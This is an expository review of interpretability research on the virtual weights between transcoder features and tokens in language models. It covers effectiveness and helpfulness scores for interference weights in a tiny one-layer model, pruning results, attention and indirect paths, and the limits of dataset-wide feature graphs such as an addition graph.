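ERA and TWERA estimate how much a source adds to a target's input, but not whether the change in the target affects the model's predictions. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), Turner, Wu and Batson of Anthropic measured that effect in a model small enough that they could write out every virtual weight. They scored each weight's effectiveness, which is the size of its effect on the model's output probabilities, and its helpfulness, which is how much the loss rises when they remove it. An interference weight is one that has almost no effect or makes the loss worse, which is the loss-based definition Olah and colleagues had used in their toy model.

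### A fully expanded one-layer model

The transformer has a single layer, with a residual stream of 256 dimensions, four attention heads and an MLP of 1,024 neurons. It has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and reads up to 1,024 tokens at a time. It encodes word order by adding a fixed vector for each position to the token's embedding. The model has no bias terms or normalisation. Turner and colleagues trained it on about 98 million tokens of English text and code, then trained a transcoder with 4,096 features on its MLP.

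They treat the 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions as one list of 5,120 possible inputs. The virtual weights among inputs, features and logits fall into six families. In the table, "OV" marks weights that pass through the part of an attention head that copies information, and "QK" marks weights that determine where a head attends.

| Family | What one weight connects | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
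| Tokens→Logits | An input to an output token, directly | 21.0 million |
| Features→Logits | A transcoder feature to an output token | 16.8 million |
| Tokens→Features | An input to a feature at the same position | 21.0 million |
| Tokens→OV→Logits | An input to an output token, through one head | 83.9 million |
| Tokens→OV→Features | An input to a feature, through one head | 83.9 million |
| QK | A pair of inputs to one head's attention score | 104.9 million |

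The total is 331,350,016 weights, for a model with 2.9 million parameters. The expanded model gives exactly the same outputs as the original when the transcoder's error is added back on each token.

The table has no family for weights between two features because all the features read the same stream and write to the same output. The study therefore covers connections into and out of transcoder features, and its results apply to feature-to-feature weights only by analogy.

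### Effectiveness

Suppose that on some token the weight adds $a_i$ to the logit of output token $i$, and let $p$ be the model's output probabilities. Removing the weight subtracts $a_i$ from each logit and gives new probabilities $p'$. The usual measure of the difference between two distributions is the KL divergence, in nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). Here it works out to

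$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,p') = \mathbb{E}_p[a] + \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-a}\big] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}_p(a),$$

where $\mathbb{E}_p$ and $\text{Var}_p$ are the mean and variance over the vocabulary, weighted by $p$. For small $a$, the logarithm is approximately $-\mathbb{E}_p[a] + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}_p(a)$, so the means cancel and half the variance remains. The mean drops out because only differences between logits affect the probabilities.

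Fisher effectiveness is the average of this quantity over the dataset. The name comes from the Fisher information matrix, which expresses the same variance in matrix form. For a weight $w$ into a single logit $j$, the only non-zero entry of $a$ is $sw$, where $s$ is the source's activation. The variance is then $p_j(1-p_j)(sw)^2$, which gives the closed form

$$\text{fisher}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big].$$

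If the source is an input token, $s$ is 1 when the token is present and 0 otherwise. If the source is a feature, $s$ is the feature's activation. For a path through a head, $s$ is the head's total attention to that token.

The factor $p_j(1-p_j)$ is largest when $p_j = 0.5$ and almost zero when $p_j$ is near 0 or 1. A weight that adds 2 to a logit scores 0.42 nats on a token where $p_j = 0.3$, but only 0.0002 nats where $p_j = 0.0001$. A large weight can therefore have little effect if the rest of the model makes its output token very unlikely whenever the source is active.

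The exact divergence in the first case is 0.30 nats, so the approximation overstates it by 40%. *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances* (2026) makes a similar objection to Fisher scores for ordinary parameters: they rely on an expansion that holds for tiny changes, but removing a weight is often a large change. The error probably matters little for ranking, since the effectiveness of the weights from a single token can vary by ten orders of magnitude.

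### Helpfulness

The loss on one token is $\log Z - z_t$, where $z_t$ is the logit of the correct next token and $Z$ is the sum of $e^{z_k}$ over the vocabulary. Removing a weight into logit $j$ multiplies $e^{z_j}$ by $e^{-sw}$, so

$$\frac{Z'}{Z} = 1 - p_j\big(1 - e^{-sw}\big).$$

If $j$ is not the correct token, the loss changes by the logarithm of this ratio. If $j$ is correct, removing the weight also lowers the correct logit by $sw$, which raises the loss by the same amount. Averaging over the data gives

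$$\text{helpfulness}(w) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\log\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + sw\,\mathbf{1}(j = t)\Big].$$

If a weight adds 2 to a logit with $p_j = 0.3$, removing it raises the loss by 1.70 when token $j$ comes next and lowers it by 0.30 when another token does. The weight therefore lowers the average loss if token $j$ comes next more than about 15% of the time.

Because a typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others, it takes a lot of text to find out which effect is larger. Turner and colleagues measured sampled weights over a billion tokens. Even for weights with a clearly positive average, individual batches of about 16,000 tokens gave both positive and negative results. Measuring a weight into logits takes little compute because there is a closed form, but the other families have none. Computing helpfulness for every weight would have taken too much compute, even for this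 model.

If a weight into a logit were a free parameter and training had found its best value, it could not be harmful on the training data. The loss is convex in that weight, so setting it to zero could not give a lower loss than its best value. Virtual weights can be harmful because training cannot adjust them one at a time. Insufficient training may also contribute. The loss was still falling when training ended, so some of the harmful weights might have shrunk with more data.

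### Weights that act through features or attention

A weight into a feature affects the output through that feature. Turner and colleagues calculate the change in the feature's activation, $\Delta f$, when they remove the weight, and multiply it by the feature's logit weights $v$. The weight's effectiveness is then $\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}[\Delta f^2\,\text{Var}_p(v)]$.

$\Delta f$ is the counterfactual difference that gave source D its score in the ten-token example. Removing D would raise the target's activation from 0 to 2, so $\Delta f = -2$. If the variance of the target's logit weights is 0.1, the suppression has an effectiveness of $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 4 \times 0.1 = 0.2$ nats on that token. A simpler version would set $\Delta f = sw$ when the target is active and zero when it is not. Like ERA, it would give no credit to a weight that keeps a feature off, and it could give too much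 to one that lifts a feature only just above its threshold.

QK weights need a different calculation because they change where a head attends. Subtracting $sw$ from the attention score of one earlier position reduces the head's attention to it and increases attention to the others in proportion. Let $v_{k^*}$ be the effect on the logits of attending fully to that position, and $\bar{v}$ the head's actual effect. The direct change in the logits is proportional to $v_{k^*} - \bar{v}$, so a QK weight has no direct effect if attending fully to that position would affect the logits in the same way as the head's current attention. A similar term gives the effect through features. The formula assumes that the change in attention turns no feature on or off, and it is not exact when a token occurs several times in the context. The scores for QK weights are therefore less reliable than those for weights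 into logits.

### Reading individual tokens and features

Some paper titles in the training data are in capitals, and one example in the study is completing "ACETYLCHOLINE", the name of a neurotransmitter. The model has to predict "E" after "IN". The direct path from the current token and position raises "Mrs" most, the attention path raises "ely" most, and the MLP path raises "ATION" most. Only "E" gets a fairly high score from all three paths.

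The largest direct weight from the token "IN" goes to "utions". In the training set, "utions" never follows "IN", so the weight can only raise the loss. The increase is small because other paths keep the probability of "utions" low. The weight is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E" second, and the other top tokens were also plausible upper-case continuations.

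The median weight from "IN" is about 10,000 times less effective than the most effective one, so the useless weight to "utions" is probably still more effective than most of the others. A filter has to be fairly strict to remove it.

Raw weights can also be good enough without correction. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights go to the East Asian full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Its strongest negative weights go to Latin-script tokens such as "European" and "fran". Sorting by effectiveness hardly changes the list.

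Effectiveness worked less well on a feature that responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French. The feature's largest raw weights go to Arabic-script tokens and are either ineffective or harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moves them down the list, but its most harmful weights remain mixed in with helpful ones near the top. This is a limitation of the score, because a weight that strongly promotes the wrong token can change the output as much as one that promotes the right token.

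The most detailed example is a feature strongly active only on newlines. Its 50 strongest activations are all in blocks of repeated declarations, which are common in languages such as Java and C#. Its largest positive weights come from positions, which would suggest that it responds to a token's position in the text. The newline token has only a weak positive weight, and some other whitespace tokens have the strongest negative weights.

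The position weights are misleading because position reaches the feature both directly and through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel. Across 271 contexts, their sum was never more than about 30% of what is needed to activate the feature. Sorting by effectiveness instead ranks the newline token and the negative weights from other whitespace tokens higher.

These weights are easier to understand alongside the input from attention. In code, newlines and other whitespace tokens attend to similar earlier tokens, such as "public" and ");", and receive similar input from them. Suppose this input is 5 and the feature's activation threshold is 4. A newline with a direct weight of 0.2 raises the total to 5.2, so the feature activates, while a space with a direct weight of −3 lowers it to 2, so the feature stays off. The attention path therefore detects code, and the negative direct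 weights restrict the feature to newlines.

A score that left out complete suppression would undervalue these negative weights. The explanation also required measured activations and attention patterns, because the fixed weights alone would not have shown that the position inputs cancel or that the two kinds of whitespace receive similar input from attention.

### How many weights the model can lose

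To survey the whole model, Turner and colleagues sampled 1,111 weights across the full range of effectiveness and measured their helpfulness. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss, as expected. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the range, but only helpful ones appeared at the top. Within each family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Raw weights did not show such a consistent gap.

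They then removed weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on held-out text.

| Weights kept | Number kept | Rise in loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.070 |

The unpruned model has a loss of 3.38, compared with 8.32 for guessing uniformly. Removing 85% of the weights therefore reduces the model's improvement over guessing by about 1.4%. Removing the smallest raw weights first did far worse at every density.

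The individual effects at these cutoffs are tiny. In the version that keeps 30%, every removed weight had an estimated effect of less than 0.07 nats in total over the 537 million tokens used for scoring. But even the version that keeps 15% has about 17 times as many weights as the original model has parameters. Keeping only 1% brings the number of weights down to roughly the original model's parameter count, but it badly damages the model.

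These losses also call for caution because the expanded model adds the transcoder's error to the logits as a separate correction, which none of the 331 million weights produces. The test shows that the model can do without many of its virtual weights, but not how well the remaining ones would predict text without that correction.

Scoring weights one at a time also ignores interactions between them, an old problem in pruning research. Fisher effectiveness derives from Optimal Brain Damage, a 1990 method that ranks parameters by the curvature of the loss. *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* (2020) explains that this method assumes training has converged and neglects interactions between parameters. Fisher effectiveness doesn't require convergence, because it measures the change in the output rather than the loss, but it also neglects interactions. *Sparsity in Deep Learning*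 (2021) notes that removing the lowest-ranked weight could make the next one much more important. The newline feature suggests how the opposite could happen, since its two position inputs would each look more important alone than they are together. The pruning test partly addresses this by removing many weights at once, though only in the order of their individual scores.

### Counting the helpful weights

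A filter that kept every helpful weight would still leave tens of millions of weights, judging by a random sample of 7,765 that Turner and colleagues measured from all six families. In that sample, 47.6% of the weights had positive average helpfulness, about 40% had negative averages, and 12.7% had no effect. Many of the averages were too close to zero for the sign to be certain, but the clearly helpful weights alone made up tens of percent of the sample.

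Most of these weights help very little. The top 2.43% of the sampled weights account for 90% of the sample's total positive helpfulness (its "helpfulness mass"), and the top 13.6% account for 99%. In the full model, 2.43% would be about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of original parameters. That is far more manageable than 99 million, but the estimate depends on only about 190 sampled weights.

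It is also hard to tell what losing 10% of the helpfulness mass would do to the model. Scaled to all 331 million weights, the positive values in the sample sum to about 6 nats and the negative ones to about 0.5. If the effects simply added up, losing 10% of the positive total would raise the loss by 0.6 nats, which is a lot for a model with a loss of 3.38. Losing 1% would raise it by about 0.06, close to the 0.07 that pruning by effectiveness adds at a similar density. This supports the researchers' suspicion that no other score for individual weights would do much better.

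However, the same arithmetic also gives a reason to doubt Turner and colleagues' view that better filters have little left to gain. A helpfulness filter would also remove the harmful weights, whose effects total several times the 0.06 nats. The true gain could be much smaller, because effects don't simply add when many weights are removed together, and a few large values dominate both totals. But Arora and colleagues found that a learned ranking could bring the loss below that of the full network in their version of the toy model. Turner and colleagues did not test a full ranking by helpfulness, so their view is plausible but untested.

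### Comparison with expected attribution

Turner and colleagues plotted about 27,000 weights and found that Fisher effectiveness and expected attribution were quite similar. Their version of expected attribution already accounted for inhibition, so the similarity may not hold for ordinary ERA.

For direct weights from a token to a logit, Fisher effectiveness and the natural attribution to the output token's probability give similar rankings. The attribution is $w\,\mathbb{E}[s\,p_j(1-p_j)]$. Since $s$ is always 0 or 1 for a token, $s^2 = s$, so Fisher effectiveness is this attribution multiplied by $w/2$. Weights vary much less than the average $\mathbb{E}[s\,p_j(1-p_j)]$ in both formulas, so that average mostly determines both rankings.

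Fisher effectiveness should have a greater advantage when a feature is often active but has little influence on the output. ERA would give a high score to a strong connection into such a feature, while Fisher effectiveness would give it a low one. Even so, the researchers caution against making much of the change of metric, and think looking for better bases would be more worthwhile than refining the metric.

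The older scores also take less compute. In a deep model, a feature affects the output through many later attention heads and MLPs, so it has no fixed list of logit effects to put into the formula. Turner and colleagues say that their scores may still be useful for weights into logits, but that other families of weights in large models will need proxies that take less compute, such as ERA and TWERA. Anthropic researchers have continued to use TWERA. In a May 2026 update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's online interpretability journal, they ranked a feature's downstream connections by TWERA, which helped to distinguish features with similar activations and direct output effects.

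### A better filter or a better basis

Turner and colleagues conclude that removing interference is necessary for reading global circuits but not sufficient. They attribute the remaining density mainly to the basis, the set of units between which they calculate weights. A model can need many weights in one basis and few in another. Suppose 100 tokens often end words, 100 others often begin them, and each token in the first group raises the logit of each token in the second. That takes 10,000 token-to-token weights, all helpful. A single unit for "a word has just ended" would need only 100 incoming and 100 outgoing weights. Filtering cannot produce this simpler description because it only deletes weights between existing units.

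This is a good argument that a better basis could help, and a poor basis would likely produce the many small helpful weights observed. It does not show that a sparse basis exists, and some of the density may come from language itself. Many tokens can follow "IN", each with its own frequency, so a model would need many useful weights from "IN" even without superposition.

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) gives some independent evidence that filtering has limits, although it concerns the ordinary parameters of a vision transformer. It reports that pruning made the weights more modular but did not simplify the model at any other level. At 70% and 90% sparsity, the circuits contained about 3 and 9 times fewer weights than in the dense model. Their share of the remaining weights was no smaller, so they had shrunk only about as much as the network as a whole.

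The transcoder is one obvious part of the basis to improve. Turner and colleagues say several of its features are polysemantic, and the four attention heads probably are too. They used only one transcoder, and another might have given different counts. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) shows how much the units can depend on this choice. On a prompt where the model predicts "red", the graph from one set of transcoders contained features that closely matched individual neurons. Another transcoder had several features specific to the token "red", and the decoders of two of them could be rebuilt from four neurons each.

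Parameter decomposition is a more radical alternative that splits the trained parameters themselves into simple components, only a few of which should matter on any given input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) applies this approach to a language model. Turner and colleagues expect similar interference between these components, because the components would still communicate through the residual stream. Researchers can also train models to have few weights, which changes the model instead of its description.

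Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputes that researchers need a new basis to replace neurons. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything*, a blog post from October 2026, Cammarata argues that earlier researchers misread the evidence for superposition. He estimates from preliminary audits that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model have one main function. Mowshowitz calls the work important but somewhat overstated, and reports that interpretability researchers were less impressed than others. Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, the weights between readable units can still be unreadable. The weight from "IN" to "utions", for example, connects two tokens and involves no neurons.

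No other group appears to have repeated Turner and colleagues' measurements on a second model. Repeating them with several transcoders on a fully trained model of two or more layers would show how much of the density depends on the choice of features, and would provide the first such scores for weights between features.

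## How far fixed weights predict what happens on a given prompt

Even without interference, a virtual weight would describe only part of what one feature does to another. Ameisen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of path from a source feature to a target. A residual-direct path runs straight along the residual stream at one token. An attention-direct path passes through one or more attention heads but no other feature, and an indirect path passes through at least one other feature. An edge in an attribution graph combines the direct paths:

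$$A_{s \to t} = a_s V_{st} + \text{attention-direct part}.$$

On a given prompt, attention, indirect paths and reconstruction error can each make the effect of one feature on another differ from what the virtual weight $V_{st}$ suggests. The virtual weight contributes to an edge only when both features are at the same token. If the source is at an earlier token, the whole edge comes from attention. Indirect paths appear in the graph as chains of edges, and whatever the transcoders fail to reconstruct appears as error nodes.

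### Weights through attention heads

The weight through a single attention head $h$, $U^h_{st} = e_t \cdot (W_{OV}^h\, d_s)$, is also fixed. For a CLT, $d_s$ is the sum of the source's decoders that write to the stream before the head reads it. On a prompt, the head contributes $a_s\,\alpha^h\,U^h_{st}$, where $\alpha^h$ is its attention from the target's token to the source's token. Because attention lies between 0 and 1, the contribution ranges from zero to $a_s\,U^h_{st}$, ignoring normalisation. The fixed weight therefore gives the contribution's sign and, for a given source activation $a_s$, its maximum size.

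For example, suppose a text has three tokens, the model has one relevant head, and the target is at the last token. The head gives 0.2 of its attention to the last token, 0.7 to the token with source 3, and 0.1 to the token with source 4.

| Source | Token | Virtual weight | Head weight | Activation | Residual-direct | Attention-direct | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Last | 2 | −1 | 3 | 6 | −0.6 | 5.4 |
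| 2 | Last | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| 3 | Earlier | 0.1 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | Earlier | 3 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Source 3 has the smallest virtual weight but the largest edge. Source 4 has the second-largest virtual weight but contributes almost nothing, because it is at a different token that gets little of the head's attention. If the amounts of attention on the two earlier tokens were swapped, source 3 would contribute 1 and source 4 would contribute 1.4. The target's total input from the four sources would fall from 14.7 to 9.9, even though the weights and source activations stayed the same.

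Real models also have paths through several heads in a row. The fixed weight for a path through head $h_1$ and then head $h_2$ is $e_t \cdot (W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} d_s)$. On a prompt, this weight is multiplied by the product of the two heads' attention, summed over every intermediate token. At each attention layer, a path can either stay in the residual stream or go through one of the layer's $H$ heads, so there are $(H+1)^L$ paths across $L$ attention layers. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, and eight attention layers lie between a feature in its first layer and one in layer 8, where Dunefsky and colleagues did their blind case studies. That gives $13^8$, or about 816 million, paths, and the virtual weight describes only the residual-direct one.

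An attribution graph adds up all these paths for one prompt in a single backward pass with the attention patterns frozen, so it does not need to list them. Without a prompt, there are no attention patterns to freeze. The basic global weights in Ameisen and colleagues' paper leave out attention-mediated interactions entirely. They consider computing a separate weight through every head, but note that this would still omit paths through several heads and would be useful only if researchers understood where each head attends.

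### Why a head attends to one token and not another

In induction, a model repeats a continuation from earlier in the text. For example, in the passage about Aunt Sally, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the second "Aunt" with "Sally". The heads responsible must be able to copy many different names, since the model would presumably say "Mary" if the passage were about Aunt Mary. Large fixed weights from "Sally" features to "say Sally" features through these heads would show that the model can copy the name, but not why it does so on this prompt, which depends on "Sally" having followed an earlier "Aunt".

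Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a method to explain such choices. A head's attention to a token starts as a score that depends on two residual stream vectors, $x_q$ at the token the head is attending from (the query) and $x_k$ at the token it might attend to (the key). The score is $x_q^T W_{QK}\, x_k$, where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. If each stream vector is a sum of feature vectors $v_i$ times their activations, plus a bias and an error, multiplying out the score gives

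$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i^{(q)} a_j^{(k)} \big(v_i^T W_{QK}\, v_j\big) + \text{bias and error terms}.$$

Each term belongs to a pair of features, one at the query and one at the key. The number in brackets is fixed, so it is a kind of virtual weight for the pair. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had already derived the same expansion for GPT-2 small in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. In models with rotary position encoding, the matrix also depends on the tokens' positions, so a pair's weight is not a single number.

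The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. A dictionary of 24,576 features, the size Ge and colleagues used, gives about 604 million pairs for each head. On a given prompt, only pairs of active features matter, so a researcher can list the largest terms.

To use these scores in a graph, a researcher must also know which heads carried each edge, which is hard to compute because the number of paths is exponential. Kamath and colleagues avoided the problem by training SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. Several heads in the same layer can still carry one edge, but no edge can pass through a chain of heads in different layers. They had also tried replacing the attention layers with a kind of transcoder and training SAEs on the attention outputs, but both approaches accumulated so much error that error nodes dominated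 the graphs. With residual-stream SAEs, edges through MLPs are no longer linear, so the method explains attention on a prompt but loses the fixed weights through MLPs that transcoders were meant to provide.

With this method, Kamath and colleagues found two steps in the Aunt Sally example. At the token "Sally", some heads attend to the preceding "Aunt" because features for first names at the query interact with features for titles at the key. These heads copy the information that the name belongs to an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads respond to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular, so they attend to "Sally" and copy it. To test the second step, the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at the key, but only in the attention calculation of the relevant heads. The model then predicted generic names for aunts instead of "Sally". They had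 to suppress the features in roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, perhaps because other heads compensate when one stops attending. Freezing the attention of the other heads reduced that number by more than half.

In another example, Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, features on the word "banana" feed the features that lead to the answer. The differences between the two sets of source features did not explain the different answers, but the edges went through different attention heads. Yellow and banana features together raise the attention of what Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads and lower that of discordance heads, while red and banana features do the opposite. Changing the colour features that these heads take as input was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No".

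The fixed weights between pairs of features tended to be positive for the concordance heads and negative for the discordance heads, and so did the eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$, which do not depend on any choice of features. A researcher could in principle look for such heads using the weights alone, although the researchers found these by tracing prompts.

Pair weights still don't determine attention, because a head divides its attention among all the available tokens using a softmax, which raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Suppose one token has a score of 4 and nine others have scores of 0. The first token gets 86% of the attention. If one of the others has a score of 6 instead, the first gets only 12%, although its own score hasn't changed. Kamath and colleagues can compute scores for every token, but they have no automatic way to find the important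 competing tokens.

### Routes through other features

Indirect paths can reverse the effect of a direct weight. Suppose a source feature has a virtual weight of 2 into a target and a weight of 1 into an intermediate feature, which has a weight of −3 into the target. If the intermediate feature is active, raising the source by 1 changes the target's input by $2 - 3 = -1$. If the intermediate feature is well below its threshold, the change is 2. The weights alone don't determine which case applies on a given prompt.

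Such routes are common. In the graphs that Ameisen and colleagues built for one capital-city analogy, the average path from an input token to the output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. The CLT's paths are shorter because it merges repeated features.

To measure influence along all routes, the researchers take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If $M$ is the resulting matrix, the total influence between nodes is

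$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots = (I - M)^{-1} - I,$$

where the $k$th power covers paths of $k$ steps. One could calculate the same sum from global weights, but it would include paths through features that are never active together. A path from source to intermediate feature on one kind of text and from intermediate feature to target on another would count as a route, even if no text ever used both links. Correcting each weight with co-activation statistics does not solve this, since both links could have high scores. The absolute values also hide cancellation, so in the example above the two routes would add up instead of partly offsetting each other.

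### What the transcoders fail to reconstruct

Fixed weights cannot describe contributions that the transcoders miss. The largest CLT for the 18-layer research model had an average normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, and the largest for Haiku had 21.7%. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* notes that the error nodes that fill this gap in an attribution graph have values specific to one input.

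Small errors at each layer can still account for much of a graph, because they accumulate along paths. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with two scores. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features or tokens rather than errors. The replacement score is stricter, because it counts only influence traced all the way back to the input tokens. On one prompt, a graph made with the largest CLT had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Per-layer transcoders had almost the same completeness score, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37. In that second graph, features and tokens supplied most of the direct input to important nodes, but most of the influence on the output could not be traced back to the input tokens.

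*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* distinguishes reconstruction (how closely a transcoder matches its layer) from replacement (how well the whole replacement model matches the original without error values). It argues that replacement matters because the replacement model should be able to explain behaviour on its own. This is especially true for fixed weights, because a global graph has no prompt from which to take error values to make up the difference.

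### Tests against the original model

The most relevant published test is therefore the one without corrections, in which the largest 18-layer CLT's replacement model matched the original model's next token on 50% of prompts. Barez and colleagues still cite this figure in their 2026 survey. Agreement on ordinary text is probably higher, because the test left out easy prompts. But the replacement model also used the original's attention layers, which recomputed their patterns as usual, and a set of feature-to-feature weights doesn't include that computation. A researcher who understood all of this replacement model's fixed weights, thresholds and attention would still be explaining a model whose next token differs from the original's on half of the test prompts.

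The other tests used graphs built for individual prompts. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn over a window of three layers and compared the relative change in later features with the influence $B$ from the graph. The rank (Spearman) correlation was 0.72, and relatively few feature pairs had a large influence and no measured effect, or the reverse. The correlation uses absolute values, so it does not test whether the graph correctly predicts which features rise and which fall.

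They also tested how well different measures predict the effect of removing a feature on the model's output. Total influence predicted it best, followed by the feature's direct edge to the output, and then its activation. This is discouraging for global weights, which contain only the residual-direct part of direct edges. Still, direct edges seem to carry useful information, since they did better than activation.

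Steering experiments that confirm a direct edge are weaker evidence than they appear. With attention frozen, changing a source's activation is almost certain to change a later target's input by the amount the edge predicts, because the change and the prediction come from the same inner products. Ameisen and colleagues say that direct interactions are "nearly forced to be confirmed", and that the real test is whether later knock-on effects occur. The same applies to fixed weights. Artificially activating a source with a large interference weight will raise the target's input as predicted, even if the two features are never active together in ordinary text.

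The researchers tested knock-on effects only coarsely in their case studies. They usually changed groups of features together and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. They often had to set features to negative multiples of their original activation to change the output. For one feature in a prompt about acronyms, a factor of −1 had only a minor effect, while −5 had a clear one. Results like these support the general direction of a graph's claims more than the size of its edges.

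The effects of perturbations in the corrected and original models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later and agreed less after that. The full comparison included perturbing upstream features, adding random vectors to the stream, and adding features' encoder vectors. For the largest dictionary, the similarity one layer later was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, depending on the layer and the kind of perturbation. With larger dictionaries, the effects matched slightly less well in direction and clearly less well in size, so adding features does not seem to fix the problem. Per-layer transcoders gave broadly similar results for direction.

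The setting also favoured the replacement model, which had the measured errors added back, and both models used frozen attention patterns. A prediction from global weights would have neither the errors nor the attention patterns, so it would probably be less accurate, especially for features many layers apart. None of these tests used global weights, so the size of the difference is unknown.

### Comparing the weights with graphs directly

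In the closest published comparison, Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared the largest fixed weights of the layer-20 Gemma feature that activates on variants of "all" with its attribution graph on the prompt "The team completed all". Two strong connections, from features in layers 16 and 18, appeared in both. A connection from a first-layer feature to the layer-18 feature also appeared in both. On this prompt, the first-layer feature contributed 8.4 to the layer-18 feature, while the embedding of "all" contributed 60.7. The graph also contained edges, not shown by the fixed weights, that depended on the earlier words in the prompt.

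The agreement suggests that some of the largest weights matter on relevant prompts, but this is one example, and its feature depends mostly on a single token. Golimblevskaia and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that the connections would appear in every context with "all". Their other examples are less encouraging. One of the strongest connections to a layer-21 feature for insects that live on plants came from a feature for questions and FAQs. They also found the weights particularly noisy in the middle layers.

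Ge and colleagues analyze circuits only for given inputs, which they list as a limitation. They appear to use "global" for circuits that run to the model's output and "local" for circuits that explain an intermediate feature, so "global" in the paper's title probably does not mean input-independent.

The weight between two transcoder features is the same on every input, a property Ge and colleagues call "edge invariance". They therefore expect that if a source feature is the main contributor to a target on one input, the target will mostly be active on other inputs where the source is active, unless new features suppress it. The weight is constant by definition, but the prediction about activation is an empirical claim, and they do not measure how often it holds.

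Their own results show why it might fail. In GPT-2 small, an early feature for opening square brackets activates a feature for text inside brackets, mostly through one attention head. In a text with nested brackets, the opening-bracket feature contributed about 103% of the second feature's activation inside the inner brackets. Just after the inner bracket closed, it contributed 314%, and a closing-bracket feature cancelled most of the excess. The head's attention to an opening bracket also declined as the text continued. In another task, GPT-2 had to predict which of two people received an object. When the researchers swapped the names at the start of the sentence, the model used the same attention heads but completely different features.

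No published work appears to measure how well raw virtual weights, ERA or TWERA predict attributions across many prompts. A test would need attribution graphs for prompts that were not used to calculate the activation statistics. For each target, it would rank the possible sources by each global score and compare the ranking with the edges in those graphs. As with the re-ranked game feature, the baselines should include co-activation alone and shuffled weights.

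The result would depend on which candidate sources the test includes. The test would be easier if it included only sources already active at the target's token, because the residual-direct contribution is then just the virtual weight times a known activation. Ranking all earlier features would be harder, because the scores would also have to predict which sources are active. ERA and TWERA should have an advantage over raw weights in this harder test, since they include typical activations.

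It would also help to compare each score separately with the residual-direct contribution, the full edge, and the effect of removing the source from the original model. A score that predicted the residual-direct contribution well but not the full edge would be missing the effect of attention. If it predicted edges well but not the effects of removal, it would be missing indirect paths, reconstruction errors, or the target's threshold. The prompts should include induction and other tasks that depend on attention, and the targets should include features that are inactive only because of suppression, which ordinary graphs leave out.

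Before doing any of this, researchers could report what share of the absolute input to active features arrives by residual-direct paths. For the four sources in the table, that share is 8 out of 15.9, or about half. Existing attribution tools compute the full edges, and computing the residual-direct part requires only the source activations, the virtual weights and the normalisation divisors. If the share were small in the middle layers of a real model, better corrections for interference would barely improve predictions there.

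## What dataset-wide feature graphs have and have not shown

The main evidence that global weights are useful comes from a few graphs that researchers have been able to interpret. In these graphs, each node is a feature and each link is a single weight that applies across a whole dataset. The two most detailed examples are from Anthropic. Ameisen and colleagues mapped the features that a model uses to add two-digit numbers, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues examined the inputs to the features behind Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusals of harmful requests in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). The addition graph is the stronger result, mainly because researchers can check exactly what its features respond to.

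### The addition graph

The researchers used all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", where a and b run from 0 to 99. They included the prefix because the 18-layer research model adds much better with it. On these prompts, the 18-layer model gets 98.6% of the answers right and Haiku gets all of them right. The researchers kept the features that were active on at least 10 prompts and looked at the raw virtual weights among them, without the ERA or TWERA correction. Their published interactive graph covers 2,931 features of the 18-layer model. Most of their illustrations come from Haiku, which has similar families of features with clearer patterns.

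An operand plot is a 100-by-100 grid of a feature's activation at the equals sign for every pair of numbers. The pattern on the grid shows the feature's role. The table gives examples, with the number of prompts that fit each label, though a feature's actual activations may differ somewhat from its label.

| Kind of feature | Pattern on the grid | Example | Prompts that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add-function | Rows or columns | Either number ends in 9 | 1,900 |
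| Lookup-table | Separate points, often repeating | One number ends in 6, the other in 9 | 200 |
| Sum | Diagonals | The sum ends in 5 | 1,000 |
| Sum | Diagonals | The sum ends in 95 | 100 |

Some features respond to exact digits and others to rough ranges. A few are active on most prompts. Others have mixed patterns that are harder to name, but these tend to have less influence on the answer. The cutoff of 10 prompts would exclude a feature that responds to only one sum, such as 36+59.

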